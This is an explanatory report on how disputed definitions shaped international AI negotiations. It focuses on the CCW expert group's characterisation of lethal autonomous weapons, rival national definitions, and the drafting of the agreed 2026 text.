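# Disputed definitions in international AI negotiations and what they decided

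## How a definition works in an international agreement

Governments have negotiated about artificial intelligence since 2014, when states met in Geneva to discuss weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks have since spread to civilian AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy market democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019. The Council of Europe and the European Union have written binding law, the UN General Assembly has passed resolutions, and governments have issued declarations about the most capable models at a series of summits since 2023. Delegations in all these forums have argued at length over definitions, such as what counts as an autonomous weapon, what human control requires, what an AI system is, and which models are "frontier".

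The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2017, states have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) there in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party to the treaty. From 2024 to 2026, the group worked on a draft that delegates called the "rolling text". The group's Dutch Chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised it from round to round.

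### Four things a word can settle

A word in a negotiated text can determine what the text covers, what duty it creates, who owes that duty, and whether the text is legally binding. An invented example of each follows.

If states agree that companies must label the output of "chatbots", the rule covers a program that answers customers' questions but probably not one that writes whole news articles. If the agreement said "text-generating AI" instead, companies would have to label the output of both.

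The wording of a duty affects what a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays must do. If the agreement requires a doctor to "review" every result, the hospital must employ enough doctors to look at every image. If a doctor must only "be able to review" results, one doctor on call might be enough.

The same kind of substitution can move a duty from one party to another. An agreement that requires "developers" of credit-scoring AI to test it for bias makes the software company responsible for the testing. If the word is "users" instead, the bank that bought the system has to test it, perhaps without seeing the training data.

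Suppose twenty states promise to report serious AI accidents to one another. If they ratify a treaty that says they "shall report" accidents, a state that hides one breaks international law. If the promise is instead a joint declaration that they "intend to report" accidents, that state only loses some trust.

A definition alone is a poor guide to what a state has promised, because negotiators trade its breadth against the duties attached to it and whether the text is binding. A government that dislikes a duty may accept it if the definition covers few enough objects, and one that failed to narrow the definition may accept it if the text is not binding.

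### Definitions, characterisations and scope clauses

A definition fixes the meaning of a term throughout the agreement. It usually appears near the front, under a heading such as "use of terms". A state that joins the agreement accepts the definition along with the other provisions.

The GGE has avoided the word "definition" and instead uses a "characterisation" of LAWS, meaning a working description that is not a binding legal definition. In the December 2025 version of the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), such a system "can be characterized as" a certain combination of weapons and technology. This description applies only for the purposes of the group's own work, so a delegation can agree to it without conceding that a future treaty must describe the weapons in the same way.

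A characterisation differs from a definition less in practice than on paper. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, called the GGE's characterisation a "workable and principled definition" and the foundation for every provision after it. It warned states not to narrow the characterisation, because the draft's later prohibitions apply only to systems that fit it.

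A scope clause, unlike a definition, sets which activities or actors the agreement applies to. "This agreement does not apply to national defence" excludes military AI however broadly the agreement defines AI. But scope clauses and definitions can overlap. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, is preparing conclusions on non-binding agreements, and its drafting committee gave "scope and purpose" and "use of terms" separate provisions. In *Non-legally binding international agreements*, the committee's chair, Fife (2026), remarked that the provision on terms also indirectly delimits the scope. A state that loses the argument over a definition can try again in the scope clause, or the reverse. In the December 2025 rolling text, the characterisation itself contains a scope phrase, "within the scope of the application of the CCW", in square brackets, which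 mark words that states have not yet agreed.

The legal effect of a phrase also depends on where it appears in the agreement. The preamble gives the agreement's background and reasons. Lawyers use it as context when they interpret the rest, but it rarely creates a duty by itself. The operative paragraphs contain the duties, requests and decisions. In a General Assembly resolution, preambular paragraphs begin with words like "Recalling" or "Noting", and operative ones with words like "Calls upon" or "Decides". Negotiators often move a contested phrase into the preamble so that one side can keep its wording and the other can avoid the obligation. Fife describes a related case, in which the drafting committee dropped a paragraph on the usefulness of non-binding agreements from its conclusions because it was "more of a preambular nature", and left the point for the commentary.

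### Which texts bind

Treaties are the main source of legal obligation between states, which Miles (2025), in *Implied Terms in Treaties*, calls a cardinal feature of international law since 1945. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, normally by ratification. Conventions and protocols, including the protocols to the CCW, are treaties too and bind states in the same way.

A political declaration records what governments say they will do, without creating rights or obligations under international law. The AI summits have produced texts of this kind. Telling a declaration from a treaty can be hard because the test is what the participants intended. According to Fife, the drafting committee concluded that an express statement that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, though other provisions can contradict it. Without such a statement, lawyers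 have to weigh the elements of the text and its circumstances together. A modest title is weak evidence that a text is non-binding. The committee had in mind the dispute between Somalia and Kenya over their sea border, in which the International Court of Justice treated a "memorandum of understanding" as a binding agreement. Non-binding texts can also matter in law because they may count as evidence of how states understand a binding treaty.

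General Assembly resolutions are, for most purposes, recommendations to governments. The Assembly can bind members on the UN's internal affairs, such as the budget, but it cannot order them to give up a weapon. Lawyers still cite resolutions as evidence of what states believe the law to be, and a resolution that passed by a large majority is stronger evidence than one that barely passed.

OECD Decisions bind every member except those that abstained when the OECD Council adopted them. OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, but they represent a political commitment, and adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry them out. The OECD's definition of an AI system is in a Recommendation, and legislators later used it in binding law, so a definition can gain legal weight long after it was negotiated.

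States in the GGE have disagreed about what type of text to adopt. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options delegations proposed in 2020: a binding instrument with prohibitions and other obligations, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, or no new measures. In 2023, states gave the group a mandate that left the choice open by referring to an "instrument, without prejudging its nature".

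States that want no new measures rely on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which already applies to every weapon. Three of its principles come up constantly in the weapons talks. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require commanders to do what is feasible to spare civilians, for instance by verifying the target and choosing the weapon and timing carefully. These principles are a baseline for judging new wording on weapons. For example, a paragraph that forbids attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons repeats the law, whereas one that requires a person to be able to switch the weapon off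 would add to it.

### How each forum decides

The CCW works by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes if no state objects. Under its mandate, reproduced in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), the GGE also "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". One delegation can therefore block a text that all the others support. According to Digital Watch, the group could not even agree in 2021 on how to reflect its own discussions, and the next year it adopted a relatively brief report that mostly restated existing law.

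The rolling text added the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Delegates could therefore use any phrase to bargain until the last day, even one they had settled long before. They could also bargain over procedure. On 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only on an understanding about how non-governmental organisations would take part, and warned that its agreement would lapse if any of them made accusations against states. The group still adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as the Chair later told a preparatory meeting (also transcribed in United Nations, 2026). Under a consensus rule like this, supporters of a strong text have good reason to look for words that the most reluctant state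 can read in its own way. That state has little reason to compromise, because if the talks fail it keeps the freedom it already had.

In the General Assembly each state has one vote. Important questions need two thirds of the members present and voting, other questions need a simple majority, and abstentions do not count. The sponsors of a resolution can therefore keep a phrase that a few powerful states oppose and outvote them. They still have a motive to soften it, because a non-binding text gets most of its weight from the size of its majority. Vague wording helps win additional votes here, whereas in the CCW it helps get a text adopted at all. In 2025, for example, 156 states backed a draft resolution on autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that its operative part called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future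 negotiation", a phrase that points towards a treaty without setting a date to start negotiating one.

The OECD also needs the mutual agreement of its members, but it has far fewer of them, they are more alike, and experts usually work for years before the Council decides. Its 1980 privacy guidelines were developed this way. By the OECD's account, a seminar in 1974 and a large symposium in 1977 led to an expert group under the Australian judge Michael Kirby, whose work represented a consensus. Members with different legal systems want wording loose enough to fit their existing laws, but they also expect their own officials to use the result, so a definition too loose for a regulator to use would be of little value to them. The OECD still faces pressure towards vagueness, but it comes more from differences between national laws than from a wish to prevent any rule.

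### The case for ambiguity and the case against

Diplomats call wording "constructively ambiguous" when they choose it because the parties can read it in different ways. The main argument for such wording is that without it there would often be no agreement. Papić's *In Defense of Uncertainty* argues that indeterminate rules are inevitable because states' interests differ so much and some of the problems are so complex. It adds that these rules also have value of their own if international law is understood as a practice of argument. On that view, a vague rule at least gives states a common text to argue from. Papić draws examples from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has survived decades of disagreement about what its provisions require.

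The argument against leaving a term vague is that the dispute returns when somebody has to apply the text. The 1992 UN climate convention used the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities", which both rich and poor countries could accept. They have argued ever since over what each country is obliged to do.

A definition can be broad without being vague. "Software" is a broad word, but people mostly agree on what it covers, including programs that nobody has written yet. "Significant autonomy" is vague, because two honest readers can look at the same machine and disagree about whether it qualifies. A precise list goes out of date when engineers build something that is not on it. A broad definition may last longer, but a vague one does not offer that protection, so a state that wants future weapons covered has good reason to ask for breadth.

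It is hard to test whether vague wording changes what governments later do because, as Linos and Pegram (2016) point out in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, negotiators save their flexible language for controversial provisions. If governments then neglect those provisions, the cause may be the loose wording, or it may be that they never wanted the obligation. To separate the two, Linos and Pegram studied the Paris Principles on national human rights institutions, which states had had almost no opportunity to weaken. Linos, summarising the findings for general readers, reports that firm standards can change what states do even in a non-binding agreement. Linos also reports that weak recommendations on controversial points at best do not help and at worst undercut the aim, because governments put their effort into the tasks that the text specifies clearly. This is evidence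 that wording itself has an effect, but it comes from human rights bodies, and a government may find it easier to set up an ombudsman to a given standard than to give up a weapon its rivals are building.

In every dispute over AI terms, it is hard to tell whether changing a word changed what states committed to, or whether states that opposed the commitment were simply using the word to resist it. A state's response to the new wording helps show which. If a state objects to "control" but accepts the duty once the text says "judgement", the word probably mattered to it. If it goes on to object to one phrase after another, it was probably resisting the duty all along.

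The choice of a word can affect what a negotiation produces even when it does not change a state's position. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Russia refused the word "negotiate", and the final text provided only for states to "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, relays corridor talk in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If that is right, no change of wording would have won Russia over to a treaty. The substitution still mattered to other states, because those that wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules did not get one.

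## Which weapons count as autonomous: rival definitions from 2012 to 2023

By the time diplomats first met in Geneva in 2014, the British and American militaries had each defined autonomy for their own purposes, and they disagreed about whether any autonomous weapon existed. The American definition covered guns that warships had carried for decades, while the British one covered only weapons that nobody knew how to build. Over the next few years, the ICRC, France, the Netherlands, China and others brought their own definitions to the talks.

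### Defining a weapon by what it does

The US definition comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". Selecting means deciding that the weapon will engage an individual target or a specific group of targets. If a person has already made that decision, the weapon is only semi-autonomous, even if it finds, tracks and ranks the targets and times the shot. The directive also counts weapons that an operator can override as autonomous, and calls them "human-supervised". The Congressional Research Service notes that these categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

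The directive bans no category of autonomous weapon. Commanders may use supervised ones to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons do not select people as targets. Other lethal autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before fielding. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive everything except the legal review. Every system must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The United States later defended this phrase in Geneva against "human control". The Pentagon could accept a broad definition because a weapon that met it faced, at most, a review by the Pentagon's own officials.

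The department kept the definition when it revised the directive in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the only change was to drop "human" before "operator", which the 2012 text had already defined as a person. The revision did widen the exemption from senior review. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it now covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, so long as they attack equipment and not people. The old exemption had covered only crewed ships, vehicles and bases. The directive was still the basis of the US position in Geneva in 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

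The ICRC's test is similar. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes it as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selecting. A weapon can meet the test without any AI. The ICRC's example is air-defence systems, which generally run on simple rule-based software. The ICRC's definition lists no exemptions, whereas the US directive exempts mines, cyber weapons and manually guided munitions.

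Both definitions rely on the word "select", which UNIDIR pointed out has two plausible meanings. Suppose a commander loads a missile with the radar signatures of three types of enemy vehicle and sends it to search a valley. One could argue that the commander selected the targets and the missile merely matched them, in which case hardly any weapon selects targets. One could also argue that the missile selects a target when it picks one vehicle out of several, in which case many existing weapons do so. UNIDIR warned that under the US directive, officers might be tempted to name ever larger groups as "the target", such as all vehicles in an area. The weapon would then count as semi-autonomous even though it behaved like an autonomous one.

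### Defining a weapon by what it might become

The UK Ministry of Defence (2011) defined autonomy much more narrowly in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and able to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry wrote that such systems would in effect be self-aware and would have to understand a situation as well as a human does. It classed machines that followed rules, however complex, as only "automated", and concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development was autonomous.

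The UK Ministry of Defence repeated its 2011 definition in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017). The document added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". It also said that such systems did not yet exist and probably would not for many years, if at all.

A definition that covers no current weapon lets a government renounce autonomous weapons, or even support a treaty against them, without giving up anything it owns or plans to buy. The government can go on developing weapons that find and attack their own targets, and call them automated. The British advocacy group Article 36 made this complaint about the UK pledge in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, arguing that a "narrow and futuristic" definition badly undermined an otherwise very welcome commitment.

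The British definition probably did not begin as a negotiating tactic. The ministry wrote it three years before the Geneva talks, in a note that also advised officers on how to describe drones to the media, and gave moral and legal reasons for distinguishing "automated" from "autonomous". By 2017 a tactical motive was harder to rule out. The talks had been running for three years, and the new doctrine said the definitions mattered because they were tied to British policy on autonomous weapons.

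The UK has since moved away from the definition in its 2017 doctrine, which the ministry has archived. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) found "welcome flexibility" in a ministry concept note of that year, and credited pressure from campaigners and members of parliament, especially a House of Lords committee. In the GGE in 2023, the UK argued for characterising weapons by whether they can comply with IHL, because any list of technical qualities would soon be out of date. The UK may well be right about technical lists, but its approach makes the category hard to use, since nobody could tell whether a weapon belonged to it before a legal review.

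France and the Netherlands also began with narrow definitions, both of which UNIDIR reproduced. France's 2016 definition required a "total absence of human supervision", with no communication link to the chain of command, so a weapon with any such link would apparently not have counted. The Dutch definition, from 2017, covered only weapons whose attack no human could stop after launch. The Dutch government added that it saw no reason why any state would want a weapon intrinsically outside human control.

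### China's five features and Russia's exclusions

China's working paper of April 2018 listed five features, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes:

- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device after activation
- indiscriminate effects, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets
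- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its own functions beyond what people expect

If a weapon must have all five features to count as autonomous, almost no weapon qualifies, since an off switch alone would exclude it. The fourth feature, indiscriminate effect, also makes a ban largely redundant, because international humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon.

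A few days after submitting the paper, China's delegation announced that it wanted a new CCW protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would cover only their use, leaving states free to develop and build them. The think tank CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) noted that on the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were consistent if China was using its own definition, under which a swarm that its operators can recall is not a LAWS. The same article, as published by Lawfare, reports that China had already backed a binding protocol in 2016, modelled on the one against blinding lasers, so the narrow list does not fully explain its interest in a treaty.

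Russia (2018) reached a similar result by exclusion. In its working paper, it maintained that existing highly automated systems should not count as LAWS and opposed any discussion of drones under that heading. Yet it also quoted a broad working definition from its defence ministry, which described an "autonomous weapons system" as any unmanned equipment, other than a munition, designed for military tasks "under remote control by an operator, autonomously or using the combination". An ordinary remotely piloted drone meets that definition. Russia could accept a broad category within its own forces, where no international restriction depended on it.

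Russia also gave the best reasons for keeping existing weapons out of the definition. It argued that automated weapons often hit military targets more accurately than people could, and so put fewer civilians at risk. A definition based on identifying and firing at targets would cover these weapons, and would imply that states wanted people to take over these functions even where machines perform them better. The argument is strongest for air defence, where a crew has seconds to react to an incoming missile or mortar round, and many shots would come too late if a person had to approve each one. Even the UK, which said that humans always decide which targets to acquire, made an exception for Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects ships from missiles. UNIDIR thought that some states avoided broad definitions because they feared casting doubt on the legality of systems already in service.

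### Five weapons under four tests

Five cases make the practical difference between the definitions easier to see. A ship's close-in gun, such as Phalanx, detects and tracks incoming missiles with radar and shoots at them, all by itself. A radar-seeking loitering munition circles over an area until it picks up an enemy radar signal, then dives on the source. A sensor-fused anti-vehicle mine waits until its sensors recognise a vehicle, then fires. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone chooses every target. In the fifth case, a pilot locks a drone onto a target, jamming then cuts the link, and the drone completes the attack alone.

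The table applies the wording of each test to a typical version of each weapon. A government might classify a particular model differently.

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | UK doctrine, 2011 and 2017 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | Autonomous (human-supervised) | Autonomous | Automated | Not covered: the crew can stop it |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Autonomous, unless an operator chose the specific radars | Autonomous | Automated | Not covered: it does not learn |
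| Sensor-fused anti-vehicle mine | Outside the directive, which exempts mines | Autonomous | Automated | Not covered: it does not learn |
| Remotely piloted drone | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not covered: a pilot controls it |
| Drone that homes on its target after losing its link | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, if a person chose the target | Automated | Not covered: it does not learn |

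The ICRC's definition covers three of the five weapons, the US definition covers one or two, and the British and Chinese definitions cover none. The mine would meet the US definition because it selects and engages a target without an operator, but a separate clause on the directive's scope excludes it.

The last drone would become autonomous under both the US and the ICRC tests if a small software change let it look for another target when the original has gone. The directive requires that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, if they lose communications, engage only targets that an authorised operator has already selected.

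A UN report on the war in Libya described munitions used in March 2020 whose status as autonomous weapons depends on the definition. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes the report's statement that retreating forces were hunted by unmanned combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The munitions had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. Because of the "or", the passage does not establish that an autonomous weapon carried out any particular attack. If the munitions found their own targets, they were autonomous under the US and ICRC tests. Under the British doctrine of 2017 they were automated, and nothing in the passage suggests that they could learn, which China's list required.

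### From a single ban to two tiers

Russia's objection about existing weapons is strongest if states mean to ban everything the definition covers. In 2017, UNIDIR advised the GGE to separate the definition from the decision about what to restrict. States would first adopt a definition broad enough to cover every autonomous system, then identify the problematic uses within it, and only then decide what to do about them.

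At the April 2018 session of the GGE on LAWS, delegates disagreed about whether the weapons under discussion already existed, whether they had to be lethal, and whether a system with a manual override belonged in the talks. The *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records a feeling that such questions could wait, and that some delegations thought policy should drive definitions, "not the other way around".

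Support eventually grew for prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach (International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, 2022). The ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, and those that target people. For all others, the ICRC (2022) proposed limits, such as using them only where no civilians are present, and requirements that people supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

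A broad definition is much less threatening under a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Under a single ban, a navy that relies on close-in guns has to keep them out of the definition. With two tiers, the guns can meet the definition and remain legal, as long as the crew supervises them and can shut them down. The navy can then limit its objections to the list of banned weapons. Regulation might still be burdensome. A frigate on the open sea could easily obey a rule against using autonomous weapons near civilians, but an air-defence battery protecting a city could not.

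France and the Netherlands changed their approach in 2022, when they submitted a joint paper with Finland, Germany, Italy, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The eight states proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features. The old French and Dutch definitions had covered roughly the weapons that the eight states proposed to outlaw, but the discussion now included weapons that remained under some human control.

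China made a similar move the same year. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the five features, which had defined LAWS as a whole, to describe only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. States could prohibit these with a legal instrument like the blinding-laser protocol. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but stay under human control, comply with IHL, and let people suspend them at any time. China wanted states to regulate these with measures of their own choosing.

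The banned category was still almost empty, because the paper reserved prohibition for weapons with all five characteristics. The split also left some weapons in neither category. A loitering munition that does not learn and cannot be recalled, for example, lacks the fifth characteristic needed to be "unacceptable", but it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. China left itself room to negotiate by describing its list as "including but not limited to" the five characteristics and inviting more specific criteria. But the change mattered more for the scope of the talks than for what China would have to give up.

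Russia had opposed this kind of division in 2018. It warned against sorting weapons into "bad" and "good" according to the political preferences of a group of states.

### The GGE's reports of 2022 and 2023

The GGE adopted reports in both years without defining LAWS. Some delegations had never thought a definition necessary. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) favoured identifying characteristics over negotiating a definition, and Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* records an argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works without defining nuclear weapons. The comparison is not very persuasive, since governments rarely disagree about whether a device is a nuclear weapon, but did disagree about whether Phalanx is an autonomous weapon.

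*Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2022) refers to "weapons systems based on emerging technologies in the area of LAWS" but does not specify which weapons those are. It lists several proposals, including an option that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL", without endorsing any of them. Its main conclusion on these weapons is that a state is responsible for internationally wrongful acts involving them. States could agree to that without settling what the phrase covers, because they are responsible for their wrongful acts whatever weapon they use.

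The 2023 report went further on conduct. According to Digital Watch's summary, states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, train operators, and not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. This resembles the two-tier approach, which prohibits some weapons and limits the others, although the report's prohibition restates existing law. On characterisation, the group agreed only that states must consider how the technology might develop. A government that believed autonomous weapons did not yet exist could therefore accept the limits without applying them to any weapon it had.

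The functional approach gained support only in the later drafting. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". In 2018, Russia had rejected a definition based on those functions, and it could still reopen the point.

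## The agreed description of autonomous weapons: "identify", "lethal" and "capable"

In September 2026 the GGE agreed on a description of LAWS, which it had not managed to do in its 2022 and 2023 reports. The description is paragraph 25 of its final report. The talks ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Officially it was still 4 September, because the Chair had proposed to "stop the clock" until delegates finished.

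In the United Nations transcript for 31 August, Pakistan calls the paragraph describing autonomous weapons "a characterization, not a definition", although *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News, described the text as "defining" them. Pakistan also points out that the paragraph does not prohibit or permit anything by itself. States still argued over almost every word, because the report's prohibitions and restrictions apply only to systems that fit the description.

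Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, quotes the adopted wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The wording describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Of the three subparagraphs that follow, A deals with targets that people choose in advance, B with attacks that kill nobody, and C with later changes to the description.

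Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) and the website of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), together list a dozen full or partial drafts of the wider text between November 2024 and September 2026. The table shows the changes that mattered most for the description.

| Draft | New wording | What it let in or kept out |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select" a target, and engage it | Let in a system that only identified targets or only selected them, if it also engaged them |
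| May 2025 | select and engage a target | Made identification part of selection instead of a separate test |
| September 2025 | use without loss of life "does not exclude" a system | Kept in a weapon that its users aimed only at objects |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage a target" | Kept out a system that left any of these functions to a person, but let the operator set target parameters |
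| June 2026 | an exclusion if personnel determine the "specific target or group of targets" | Kept out a missile fired at a target that a person had chosen |
| 31 August 2026 | "operate together"; "with lethal force" | Loosened the link between the parts, and risked keeping out less deadly weapons |
| Adopted text | "capable of"; "in a way that results in loss of life" | Let in systems that can kill, whatever their designers intended |

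### What it means to identify a target

Both a weapon and the people who use it can be said to have identified the target. *Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli radar-seeking loitering munition. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any target is, because it compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy signatures. Before the launch, people have already decided that hostile radars are military targets, assembled the library, and set how close a match must be.

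The description requires a weapon to identify targets without human intervention. The Harpy meets this requirement if "identify" means matching an object to a profile, but not if it means drawing up the profile, because people did that. Anti-vehicle mines and ships' close-in guns would also fail on the second reading, because engineers decided in advance what a vehicle or an incoming missile looks like to the sensor. Almost every existing weapon that finds its own targets uses a profile that people drew up, so this reading would leave only machines that decide for themselves what kinds of thing to attack. That is close to the category in the British doctrine of 2011, which contained no existing weapon.

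The Chair acknowledged the problem in a 2025 background paper, which distinguished identification before a weapon's activation from identification after it. The November 2024 draft, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), has "identify and/or select", so a weapon could count as autonomous even if people had done all the identifying. The May 2025 draft dropped "identify". This was close to the ICRC's long-standing test, which treats identification as part of selection. Under that test, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person draws up the profile, because that person has not taken over a separate function.

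The December 2025 draft restored "identify" and now required a system to perform all three functions. Norway later called this "a big concession", but said it could accept the change because the same draft added a new sentence. In the version the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed, that sentence means a weapon still fits the description even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". This rules out the profile-building reading, so the description covers the Harpy again.

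Sari would still drop "identify" and use only "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification. Targeting is a long process in which people and machines share both identification and selection, so if the description lists three separate functions, a government could point to a small human contribution to one of them and claim that its weapon is exempt. The sentence on parameters rules out the most obvious excuse of this kind, but a government could still try others.

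In the last week of the talks, South Africa proposed adding to the description that a LAWS must "positively identify" its target, hoping to build in certainty and reliability. Norway agreed that weapons should be able to do this but objected to making it part of the description, because a weapon that could not reliably tell what it was attacking would then escape the rules.

### A chosen target or a class of targets

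The June 2026 draft added an exclusion to subparagraph A. A system would not count as a LAWS if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. Brazil understood the exclusion as meant to leave out "fire-and-forget" weapons, such as a missile that guides itself to a target the pilot has picked. Norway called the new draft "a marked step back". It saw no harm in covering close-in guns and some fire-and-forget munitions, because it thought they raised no particular concerns about human judgement and control.

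The ICRC warned that governments could read "group of targets" as a whole class, "such as tanks in general". A commander who sent a munition to hunt tanks would then have determined the group, so the munition would not count as autonomous even though it chose which tank to hit. Pakistan added that armed forces normally define groups by their characteristics. The exclusion would therefore cancel the sentence before it, under which a weapon still counted as autonomous even if people had set the characteristics of its targets. The description would leave out a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time, which Pakistan considered the typical case that had led states to set up the talks.

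The ICRC asked for "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to single out each target in the group. Austria, Switzerland, Bangladesh and several other states supported this. The Chair insisted on "specific group of targets". He argued that if every target had to be specific, the word "group" would be unnecessary, because the text could simply refer to targets.

Norway accepted the Chair's version after discussing it with him, and explained its understanding the next day, according to the United Nations transcript. Norway said a specific group could be a particular convoy of enemy tanks moving down a road, but not "enemy vehicles" in general. Nobody has singled out each tank in the convoy, but the tanks belong together in place and time. Norway also thought that the exclusion would not apply if an operator picked out three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield.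 This view is harder to justify, since the operator has chosen each soldier.

On 4 September the Chair read an understanding into the record before the group adopted the paragraph. According to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, he said that a "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the personnel have themselves determined, for example "a particular formation that the personnel identified". He distinguished this from a class within which the system decides what to identify, select and engage, and said that a weapon that attacks such a class remains a LAWS. This gave Pakistan and the ICRC the substance of what they wanted, though not in the text. The Chair then invited comments, and no delegation disputed the point at that meeting. A government that wants to exempt a tank-hunting munition can still cite the wording of the exclusion, but it would have to explain why it did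 not object to the Chair's understanding.

Brazil raised a separate problem about time. A loitering munition assigned one specific target may search for it for hours or even days. Meanwhile, the operator's knowledge of the surroundings goes out of date, and civilians may arrive. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also chosen the time and circumstances of the engagement. On 31 August, the Chair tried a shorter version, adding "and the moment of engagement".

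This change would have brought more weapons into the description, because adding a condition to an exclusion makes the exclusion harder to meet. The United Kingdom objected that users of existing mines, loitering munitions and guided munitions do not set the exact moment of engagement. It suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead. Singapore replied that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack in advance, only anticipate them. The United States offered "timing of attack". Israel wanted no addition, because it thought the essential question was who determines the target. The understanding the Chair recorded on 4 September dealt with who chooses the targets and did not mention how long a weapon may look for them.

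### Whether an autonomous weapon has to be lethal

The word "lethal" has been in the name of the talks since they began, but states never agreed on what it added. Russia argued that the description had to include lethality because it was part of the group's mandate, and because the description would otherwise also apply when a weapon had only damaged infrastructure. It asked for the words "causing death to a person". The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force", and China wanted the text to refer to systems designed to kill people.

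Opponents of the word "lethal" began with international humanitarian law (IHL). France and Austria pointed out that IHL has no category of lethality. Panama's delegate argued that IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects civilian objects. The delegate asked whether the text would cover an autonomous weapon if a civilian lost a limb in its attack but survived. Mexico feared that the word would exclude a whole range of weapons, and Switzerland that it would create new disputes over interpretation. Stop Killer Robots wanted to remove "lethal" from the weapons' name as well as their description.

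Norway made the more practical objection that if a weapon has to cause death to count as a LAWS, nobody can tell whether it is one until somebody has fired it. A military lawyer reviewing a new munition before purchase could not apply that test. The objection is strong against Russia's first wording, but weaker against a test of whether the weapon can kill.

In September 2025 the Chair proposed a first compromise, which kept "lethal" in the name but added that a LAWS should not fall outside the description merely because it can be used without loss of life. Delegates were still divided, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. By December the added sentence had become point B and gave damaging objects and causing injury as examples of such use.

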